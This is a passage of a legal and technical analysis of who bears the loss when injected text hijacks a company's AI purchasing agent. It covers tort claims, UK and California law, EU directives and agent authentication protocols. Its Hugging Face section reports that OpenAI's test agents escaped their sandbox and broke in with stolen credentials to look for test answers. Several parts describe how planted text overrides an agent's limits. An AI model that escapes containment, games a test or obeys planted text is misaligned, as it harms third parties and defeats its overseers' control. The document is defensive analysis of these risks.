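The factors come from the cases. According to Proskauer, the California court found that judges consider how well each side secured its systems, whether anyone had breached them before, whether a party knew that criminals were targeting the deal and said so, whether anyone overlooked errors in the messages, and whether the payer called to confirm. Harbor's failure to check with Northfield counts heavily in the table because similar failures decided *Arrow* and *Yangtze*. The factor of silence about an earlier attack comes from *Bile*.

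In the first row, Harbor has done nothing wrong and wouldn't settle for its $168,000. Its belief in the agent's authority would probably have been reasonable, so it could claim the full $300,000 price. Dividing the loss helps Harbor only when it has lost its contract claim through its own carelessness.

If the court instead follows *Prosper* and puts the whole loss on the company most at fault, Harbor would bear all $168,000. If Northfield had also kept quiet about an earlier attack, its share of the fault would have risen by only 20 percentage points, but it would bear the whole loss instead of Harbor. Under comparative fault, the same change would shift $33,600 to Northfield.

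Calling a known number to verify the order would change the split more than any other single step. If Harbor had phoned Northfield's purchasing department that way and someone there had wrongly confirmed the order, Harbor would be in Spicy World's position and Northfield would bear nearly all of the loss. The confirmation might even bind Northfield to the order. Judging by *Thomas*, calling a number that appeared only in the order would probably do little to reduce Harbor's share.

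Both companies also have a practical reason to settle the percentages themselves, because attorney fees can exceed the amount in dispute. Each ten percentage points of the loss is worth $16,800 here. In *Prosper*, where the price of the pepper was $16,950, the trial judge awarded the buyer $55,594.50 in attorney fees, though the appeals court struck out that award.

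## Add claims in tort against deployers, developers and suppliers

If the order doesn't bind Northfield and the court won't apply the fraud-loss rules, Harbor's last option is to sue in tort. A tort claim doesn't require a contract, so Harbor can also sue companies it never dealt with, such as the firm that built Northfield's purchasing software or the developer of the language model inside it. If the court instead orders Northfield to pay the price, Northfield will try to recover its $240,000 from the same companies. Both claims are difficult because tort law protects people and physical property much more readily than money.

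### The limit on claims for purely financial loss

The usual claim is negligence. In English law, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. US law is similar.

Courts readily find a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but rarely find a duty to protect a stranger's profits. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut the cable supplying a factory with electricity. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court likewise refused to compensate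 local businesses for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away.

The limit exists partly because a single careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of businesses money, and partly because businesses can deal with such losses by contract. US courts also tend to hold a disappointed buyer to its contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court rejected product-liability claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves.

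The main exception for Harbor's purposes is negligent misrepresentation, the claim Moffatt won against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice. Courts also make exceptions for some other special relationships, and Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that they should extend the exceptions to some economic injuries caused by AI models.

Harbor can argue that its loss isn't purely financial, because a thief has its parts. Northfield would reply that nobody damaged the parts and that Harbor handed them over itself. It's uncertain which argument would succeed, but Harbor's position is better than that of a company whose agent sent money to the wrong account. Northfield would find it harder to argue that its own loss isn't purely financial, because the loss is money it owes for parts it never held.

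### Negligence in securing or supervising the agent

Harbor could easily identify what Northfield did wrong. Northfield let its agent read outside web pages and then place orders, put the spending limit where planted text could override it, and had nobody review large purchases. Harbor could also show foreseeability without much difficulty, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned companies to assume that some prompt injections would succeed.

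The duty of care is harder to establish. A federal court in Houston rejected the negligence claim in *Benchellal*, the wire-fraud case between two counterparties. Harbor could point to Northfield's letter and the earlier orders as signs of a special relationship, but such relationships are common between suppliers and customers.

Negligent misrepresentation avoids part of this problem. An order implies that the customer wants the goods, and that was false here. Northfield had also presented the agent as ordering on its behalf, so it would struggle to deny that the statement was its own. But Harbor must show that its reliance was justified, and a court that has rejected apparent authority because of the strange delivery address will probably reject this claim for the same reason.

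In ordinary negligence, Harbor's failure to call Northfield would normally reduce its damages rather than defeat its claim, except in the few US states where any carelessness by the claimant bars the claim. Harbor should therefore plead both claims. Its weak point in negligence is the duty of care, and in the other claim it is Harbor's own reliance.

### The UK Taskforce's statement of July 2026

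The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has published the fullest account of how these rules apply to AI in English law. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, doesn't bind courts. It excludes harm that someone responsible for the AI caused deliberately, and Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that it also leaves out how AI systems form contracts.

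The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain and negligence to govern most of the rest. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that the earlier draft treated the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. Even if the elements are the same, a claimant with an economic loss still has to persuade the court that the defendant owed a duty of care.

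#### No vicarious liability for software

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving. The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the wrongdoer must itself be legally liable, which software cannot be.

An employer is liable for harm that a human clerk negligently causes at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk well, but when software replaces the clerk, the claimant has to find a careless human decision behind the harm. At Northfield that would be the decision to rely on a written limit. Northfield is vicariously liable for the employee who made that decision, because an employer remains responsible for staff who use AI carelessly.

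Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that a company can't discharge them by handing the work to someone else. A hospital owes its patients a duty of this kind, and it can be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. Nothing suggests that a buyer of parts owes its suppliers such a duty.

#### Causation when an outsider intervenes

Under English law, a claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The Taskforce thinks this test will often work for AI. If the defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the claimant's favor. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or guardrails to test whether the loss would still have happened.

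In Northfield's case, a simulation would quickly show that a hard limit in the ordering system blocks a $300,000 order. It is harder to prove that a safer model would have ignored the planted text. If the existing model follows the text in 80 runs out of 100 and a safer one follows it in 30, the safer model would probably have prevented the loss, but nobody can be sure about this order.

Several companies may each contribute to a loss even though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. English law sometimes accepts a "material contribution" as proof of causation then, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI. It also mentions *Fairchild* (2002), where materially increasing a risk was enough, but courts have not applied that exception outside personal injury.

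Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer probably isn't liable when a criminal misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which isn't normally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. But when the AI acts autonomously, the Taskforce considers liability "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

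A hijacked agent falls into both categories, because the outsider misused it and it then chose a supplier and placed the order without further human input. Northfield probably loses under either category, because it could have prevented the misuse with an ordinary software check. The category matters much more for a developer. If the hijacking counts as misuse, the developer has a good defense unless it, too, could and should have prevented the attack.

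#### Developers of general-purpose models

The Taskforce distinguishes the maker of a narrow application from the maker of the general-purpose model underneath. A firm that sells software for buying industrial parts can predict how customers will use it and what an error would cost. A model developer can't foresee every use, so the Taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that are unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. But purchasing agents are now a foreseeable use, so this argument will not help every model developer equally.

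A developer that creates a "source of danger" without suitable safeguards could also be liable, but the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman thinks the comparison with knives may be weaker than the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of a powerful model can do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

Application developers are more likely than model developers to be liable, but may not be able to recover the money from model developers. The Taskforce adds that a developer may assume a duty of care by issuing updates to deal with known risks. A&O Shearman points out that withholding updates to avoid this duty makes a loss more likely and could itself be careless.

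### California's ban on blaming the AI

Suppose Harbor sues both Northfield and the software developer in California, and each argues that the agent caused the harm by itself. AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, bars that defense. Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents the law as a response to cases such as chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves.

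AB 316 doesn't create a new claim. Harbor still has to prove a duty of care, a breach and a loss that the law compensates. The statute allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or company. Northfield could therefore blame the developer for weak defenses against injection, the developer could blame Northfield for the missing limit, and both could blame Harbor for not calling. Yao (2026) similarly concludes in *Acting with AI* that the law doesn't determine how to allocate responsibility between user and developer.

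Northfield could also blame the outsider. AB 316 probably permits this defense, because claiming that a thief hijacked the agent is different from claiming that the agent acted autonomously. The ban therefore restricts defendants more when an agent simply makes a mistake than when someone hijacks it.

### Product liability and the European directives

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives examples of software makers' legal protection weakening, including a claim brought after a fatal car crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Harbor's claim involves no injured person or damaged property, so it would have trouble even if the court treated Northfield's agent as a product.

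In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The act then applies to death, injury or damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review how the act treats pure software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss.

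If Northfield and Harbor were German companies, the directive would give neither of them a claim. A self-employed buyer might still claim for a computer that a defective agent ruined, provided the buyer also used it at home. The directive will affect companies mainly as defendants, including when they supply a component of somebody else's product.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to businesses because it wasn't limited to claims by individuals. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU has dropped it, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

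### Amazon v. Perplexity

A developer may also face a claim from the company whose system its agent enters. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), and Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

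In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on August 4. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

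The court's decision depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges said the result could be different for an agent that was more autonomous or had a more direct connection. They ruled only on Amazon's chances of success, not on the final merits, and left open claims in contract and tort.

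The ruling supports treating Northfield, the agent's user, as the company that entered Harbor's ordering system. It protects Northfield's software developer less if the agent runs on the developer's servers and connects directly to Harbor. Even then, Harbor would struggle to show unauthorized access, because it had let the same agent place orders before and its complaint is about a false order, not about the agent's access to the system.

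### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's system without any outsider telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that should have had no access to the internet. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

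The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers, and Hugging Face's investigation pointed to the same motive. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. California later alleged in its complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

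California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua, the state's two grounds are unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is interference with rights the public shares. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

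OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a poor answer on foreseeability, because if every lab knows that agents behave this way, OpenAI had reason to expect it. It may still be a fair complaint about selective enforcement.

California is seeking court orders, surrender of profits, restitution of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. It isn't claiming damages for Hugging Face, so the suit won't establish what one company can recover from another. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, the evidence of earlier incidents would help it. But much of its loss might be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and OpenAI could invoke the limit on recovering financial loss.

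The federal hacking law allows claims for some financial losses, starting at $5,000. Hugging Face would be better placed than Amazon in one respect, because no customer had sent OpenAI's agents to its site. But it would have to prove that a person or company intended the access. OpenAI could argue that nobody there intended its agents to leave the test, and it isn't clear that AB 316 would bar that defense to a federal claim.

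### Agents that combine at run time

OpenAI ran all the agents in that attack. Commercial agents often come from different companies and start working together only when a task requires it, which makes it hard to say what the defective product was.

Under section 5 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of US products liability law, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it into a larger product and the integration made that product defective. The maker of a sound valve isn't normally responsible when someone else installs it in a badly designed boiler, because the boiler's manufacturer chose the combination and could test it.

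In the dispute with Quill, the sourcing company, the agents, the models inside them and the catalogue could come from six different companies. Each agent might have passed its own tests, but none of the makers designed the combination, so Harbor would have to show that one component was defective by itself.

The obvious design defect to allege is vulnerability to prompt injection, but US design-defect claims often require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. A developer could answer that nobody has found a complete cure. Harbor's better argument is that the purchasing software had no spending limit outside the model, since such a limit is inexpensive and effective. If the software offered one and Northfield left it off, the fault is again Northfield's.

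The EU directive also makes a component's maker liable if the main manufacturer integrates or connects the component, or consents to someone else doing so. An agent developer that approves a list of compatible services may have consented to those connections. Consent is harder to show if the agent found the service in an open directory.

Harbor might also sue the catalogue's owner for failing to keep the planted text off its page. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that users post, which would cover text planted in a product review. The protection less clearly applies if the outsider hacked the site and changed the page.

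### Yao's framework for dividing responsibility

Instead of looking for the defective component, Yao asks at what point the agent left the task its user had authorized. Courts would use the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
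4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as a large payment, without asking for confirmation?

The answers determine which existing doctrine applies. If a person controlled each step, the agent was a tool and ordinary product rules apply. If the agent chose an unauthorized way to pursue an authorized goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent replaced the goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the employer's business. The user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. A separate branch covers people who follow an AI's advice and borrows from professional malpractice.

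In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats this as an unauthorized way to pursue the man's goal and would hold responsible whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

Northfield's order is harder to classify. Buying parts was the authorized goal, but shipping them to a thief served a different one, which suggests a frolic. In Yao's four examples, however, no outsider gives the agent a new goal. Under Yao's approach, the developer would be strictly liable for Northfield's whole loss unless the court also counted Northfield's negligence in leaving its agent without a hard limit. The court should count it, because Northfield chose the agent's permissions and was in that sense its deployer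 as well as its user.

The comparison with contractors also discourages close supervision, because a user who gives the agent only a general goal and never looks at its methods is less exposed to liability than one who supervises closely. Gervais and Nay would do nearly the opposite and put more risk on a deployer that grants more autonomy. Their rule is fairer to Harbor, which had no say in how much autonomy Northfield's agent had.

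Yao's proposed standard of care is easier to adopt. A "Reasonable Agent" would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose its uncertainty and sources, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court could hold missing logs against the company that controlled them. Northfield's developer would fail the first requirement if its software could place a $300,000 order without confirmation from someone at Northfield.

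### Harbor's claim against Northfield and the developer

Suppose a US court accepts that both Northfield and the developer of its purchasing software owed Harbor a duty of care, and assigns 60% of the fault to Harbor, 30% to Northfield and 10% to the developer. Harbor can then recover $67,200 of its $168,000 loss.

Who pays that sum depends on further rules, which also vary by state. Under joint and several liability, Harbor can collect the whole $67,200 from Northfield, which can then claim $16,800 from the developer (a claim called contribution). Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Some states also let the court assign part of the fault to a wrongdoer who isn't in the lawsuit, such as the thief. The last row of the table assigns half the fault to the thief and divides the other half in the same proportions as before.

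| Rule | Northfield pays | Developer pays | Harbor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, no share for the thief | $67,200, or $50,400 after contribution | $16,800, to Northfield | $100,800 |
| Several only, no share for the thief | $50,400 | $16,800 | $100,800 |
| Several only, half the fault assigned to the thief | $25,200 | $8,400 | $134,400 |

If the developer is insolvent, Northfield bears the unpaid $16,800 under the first rule and Harbor bears it under the second. In England, Northfield could seek contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

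The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the developer owed Harbor a duty. The developer had no dealings with Harbor, and the loss is at least arguably financial. The claim is more plausible against a company that sells purchasing software than against the developer of a general-purpose model, which could argue that it did not design the ordering process or decide what the agent could spend.

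Contribution won't help Northfield if it owes Harbor the price, because in the US contribution generally applies between parties liable in tort for the same harm, and the price is a contract debt. Northfield would have to sue the developer for its own $240,000 loss. The limit on financial loss would probably defeat a negligence claim between two companies that already have a contract, so Northfield's recovery would depend on what the developer had promised and on any cap in their agreement.

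## Verify agents: what identity and authentication systems prove

All of these claims arise after the parts are gone. Harbor might have prevented the loss if its sales agent had checked the order before accepting it, and several groups are building systems to automate such checks. The systems prove different things, so a supplier first has to decide what it needs to know.

### Five things a supplier may want proved

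| What Harbor may want proved | What can prove it | The Northfield order |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent the order | A credential that only that agent can use | Northfield's usual purchasing agent sent it |
| Which company stands behind the agent | A trusted issuer's statement linking the two | Northfield did |
| What the agent may do | The company's own signed statement of the limits | The agent had a $50,000 limit that Harbor couldn't see |
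| That nobody altered the order on its way | A digital signature on the order | Nobody did |
| That the company wants this deal | Approval of this order by a person with power to give it | Northfield didn't want it |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if any character of the message has changed. But the signature shows only which key produced it. If an outsider tricks an agent that holds the key into signing a false order, the signature is still genuine.

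Harbor could therefore have verified the agent, the company and the text of the order, found nothing wrong, and still shipped the parts to the thief.

Many companies can't yet even prove which agent is acting. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. A supplier then struggles to tell the agent from the person, and the logs record the agent's actions as the person's.

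### Authenticated delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to prove who stands behind an agent and what it may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use for logins and for letting one service read data held by another. At Northfield it would work as follows:

1. A purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other companies. The provider issues a user token, which is a signed record of who the manager is.
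2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token with a unique identifier and, optionally, a description of its abilities and weaknesses.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that authorizes the agent to act. It refers to both of the other tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.
4. The manager writes the limits into the delegation token, for example orders of up to $50,000 for delivery to Northfield's two plants. The token also has an expiry date.
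5. The agent presents the tokens with its order. Harbor's software confirms with the provider that they are genuine and current, then compares the order with the limits.
6. If Northfield loses confidence in the agent, it revokes the delegation token, and later checks fail.

The proposal addresses the weakness that caused the Northfield dispute. South and colleagues call existing limits one-sided, because a company can restrict its agent without the other side learning of it. In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having a physician's full abilities and sends it a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the physician relies on an incomplete diagnosis. If the portal had received notice of the limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

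South and colleagues propose building on limits that ordinary software can check exactly, such as an amount or a delivery address, because these still hold when someone has tricked the agent. A manager could write the limits in plain English and have a language model turn them into formal rules for the manager to review. This translation gives attackers a new target, since injected text could make the rules broader than the manager intended.

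The design also depends on the supplier checking each order against the limits. If Harbor's software accepts the tokens without making that check, it will not reject an order for exceeding the limits.

In a chain of agents, the second agent would restate the limits in terms its own system can enforce and send them back for approval. Quill's agent would have replied that it could spend up to $40,000 on parts for Northfield's plant. Quill's ordinary software could then have blocked the $300,000 order.

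### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

A signed mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what an agent may do, within which limits and for whom. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses mandates to replace the buyer's click on a "buy" button. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, gives the work to five roles, though one company can fill several of them:

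- the shopping agent, which finds the goods and assembles the purchase;
- the merchant;
- the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, such as a card number for one purchase;
- the merchant's payment processor;
- the trusted surface, a screen on which the buyer reads and signs mandates. No language model may run it.

Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. If the buyer is present, the buyer sees the final purchase on the trusted surface and signs both. If the agent is to buy alone, the process has more steps:

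1. The shopping agent drafts "open" mandates, which set conditions for a future purchase, such as a maximum price.
2. The buyer reads and signs them on the trusted surface. They contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends a signed statement of the items and the price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. A digital fingerprint of the merchant's statement ties the mandates to it.
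5. The credential provider compares the payment mandate with the buyer's conditions. If they match, it releases the means of payment.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its own statement and with the buyer's conditions, and the processor confirms that the payment belongs to this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, or an error if a check failed.

AP2 treats a shopping agent that runs on a language model as "a potential attacker", so conventional software must carry out all the checks. This assumption is sensible for prompt injection. If an outsider takes over the agent after the buyer has signed the conditions for a purchase, the agent can't change them, and the merchant's software will reject a purchase that breaks them.

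An outsider who reaches the agent earlier has a better chance. The agent drafts the mandates, so planted text could raise the price limit in the draft, leaving the buyer as the only safeguard. The agent also decides which conditions to show each verifier, because the specification calls for withholding irrelevant ones for privacy. A deceived agent might leave out the condition that matters, so designers should make spending limits impossible to withhold.

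Reuse of mandates is another weak point. The specification forbids an agent from presenting its open mandates again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a merchant that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has complied. A credential provider that handles all the buyer's payments can detect reuse more easily.

AP2 only partly fits the Northfield order. Its first version supports card payments and similar methods, with bank transfers planned, whereas Harbor sold on credit and sent an invoice. The checkout mandate would still have been useful to Harbor, but no credential provider would have checked the payment. AP2 also doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it wouldn't apply to Quill.

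Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for catalogs and checkouts, the mandates also apply only if the seller and the buyer's platform both list them among their capabilities, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

In a dispute, the two mandates and their receipts can show what the buyer approved and what each participant saw. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that a signature can prove what a user authorized, but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in the user's interest.

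### How far the standards have come

NIST has not yet published a practice guide on agent identity. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to link that action to a person's approval, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection. These are the right questions for a dispute like Northfield's. But the first phase covers agents inside an organization and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", so it won't directly address how Harbor should treat an unknown customer's agent.

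The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference notice, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as open for comment ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for super intelligence). NIST has released a summary of the responses and will publish more material in stages. In October it added a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

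NIST's work on stolen credentials is further along. In September 2026, it issued final guidelines on protecting login and access tokens from theft (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are not specific to AI agents.

Most of the internet standards that NIST is considering already exist or are well advanced. They prove different parts of what Harbor wants to know.

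| Standard | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms which user logged in |
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access to an account without the password |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Replaces broad permissions with detailed ones |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless alone |
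| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carries permissions along a chain of services and narrows them at each step |

None of these standards establishes that a company wants a particular deal, and existing products may not deliver what the standards do cover. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed results people expect from identity systems and what developers have built.

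Payment standards are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for secure logins, announced a working group on how agents prove their identity. A second group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is writing payment specifications, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a compatible system that lets users authorize and control what agents do for them. One of the alliance's aims, according to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, is to distinguish actions a user starts from actions an agent starts. NIST describes the alliance's work on agent logins as in its early phases.

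EMVCo, the technical body for chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give merchants, card issuers and networks access to information about what the consumer authorized, which they don't routinely exchange today. Because the framework focuses on consumers, a supplier selling to a company on credit may have to wait longer for an equivalent.

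### Testing the checks against the four causes of a bad order

A false order can come from an impostor, someone using stolen credentials, an agent deceived by an outsider, or an agent that made a mistake. In the table, each check is assumed to work as intended.

| Cause of the order | Check of agent and company | Short-lived credentials tied to a key | Signed limits | Fresh approval by a person |
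|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, since the impostor has no signed permission | Stops it |
| Stolen credentials | Doesn't stop it | Often stops it | Cap each order | Usually stops it |
| Deceived agent | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Cap each order | Stops it if the person reads the order |
| Error without an attacker | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Cap each order | Stops it if the person reads the order |

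Identity checks work best against impostors. In Microsoft's test, agents with official-sounding names obtained private information even though nobody had verified whom they worked for. A platform that required each agent to present a credential from its company would have exposed them, unless the issuer had been fooled too.

Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST notes that companies often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If a token is tied to a secret key, a thief needs the key as well, and a short lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used. Neither measure helps much if the thief controls the computer where the agent signs its messages.

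An agent deceived by planted text still passes every identity check. Only a limit that the text can't change, or approval from someone outside the agent, could expose the problem.

The Grok and Bankr case shows the difference between identity and permission. The payment instruction came from Grok's own account, so a better login check would have changed nothing. Requiring a signed mandate would have made a difference, because according to Bankr nobody at xAI administered the wallet, which suggests that nobody there would have signed one.

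### What a credential changes in law

A delegation token can be the manifestation that apparent authority requires. Like an agent card, it is Northfield's own statement to suppliers, even though the agent delivers it.

It is crucial what the credential covers. A token that proves only that Northfield runs the agent is like the company email address in *CSX*, which suggested an association with the company but not the authority to buy railcars. A token stating that the agent may order parts on Northfield's account is much closer to Northfield's letter.

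Harbor also needs to know that the person who signed had the authority to do so. A delegation token might prove that a junior employee gave the agent a $1 million limit without proving that the employee was authorized to spend $1 million. Under the English rule in *Freeman & Lockyer*, that gap could defeat Harbor's claim. A credential that the company issues through its purchasing system is safer for a supplier than one that an individual employee creates.

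#### A limit the supplier can read

If the token contains a $50,000 spending limit, Harbor can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $300,000. It shouldn't matter that no employee at Harbor read the token, because Harbor chose to let software read its orders.

A limit that Harbor's software can't read is harder to judge. If Harbor advertised support for the format, a court should treat Harbor as knowing the limit. If Northfield merely attached an unfamiliar file to its orders, Harbor could argue that Northfield never effectively communicated the limit. A careful buyer would state the limit in its letter to suppliers as well.

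The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that companies offering shopping agents consider protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority. Northfield also has reason to do so, because a published limit protects it in a way its secret limit did not.

A purchase within the spending limit may still be unauthorized. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent with permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies. The record may not show whether the agent was allowed to change brands, buy from an unfamiliar merchant or pay for faster delivery. A court would still have to interpret the buyer's instructions to decide whether the agent had actual authority. The seller could also argue that the agent had apparent authority because the signed permission reasonably covered the purchase.

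#### Agreed checks and harder denials

South and colleagues compare their system to the agreed security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If Northfield and Harbor had agreed to check tokens, and Harbor had skipped a check that would have exposed the order, Northfield could try to rely on section 10 of the act. Harbor would again object that the order arrived intact. The companies could avoid this argument with an ordinary contract term saying that orders above the signed limit don't bind Northfield.

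Strong authentication can also hurt the buyer. If an order carried its agent's valid signature, Northfield would find it almost impossible to deny that the agent sent it, and would have to argue lack of authority or mistake instead.

A buyer's liability can depend on whether it revoked its agent's token. If Harbor had agreed to check for revoked tokens before each sale, it could hardly claim to have relied on one that Northfield revoked the day before. But if a buyer forgets to revoke a retired agent's token, suppliers still have a current, signed statement that the agent may place orders.

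### The Northfield order with signed permissions

Suppose first that Northfield's agent carries a signed limit of $50,000 per order. If Harbor's software checks the limit, it rejects the $300,000 order within seconds and nobody loses anything. If Harbor has agreed to read these limits but its software ignores this one, Harbor's claim of apparent authority fails and it loses $168,000.

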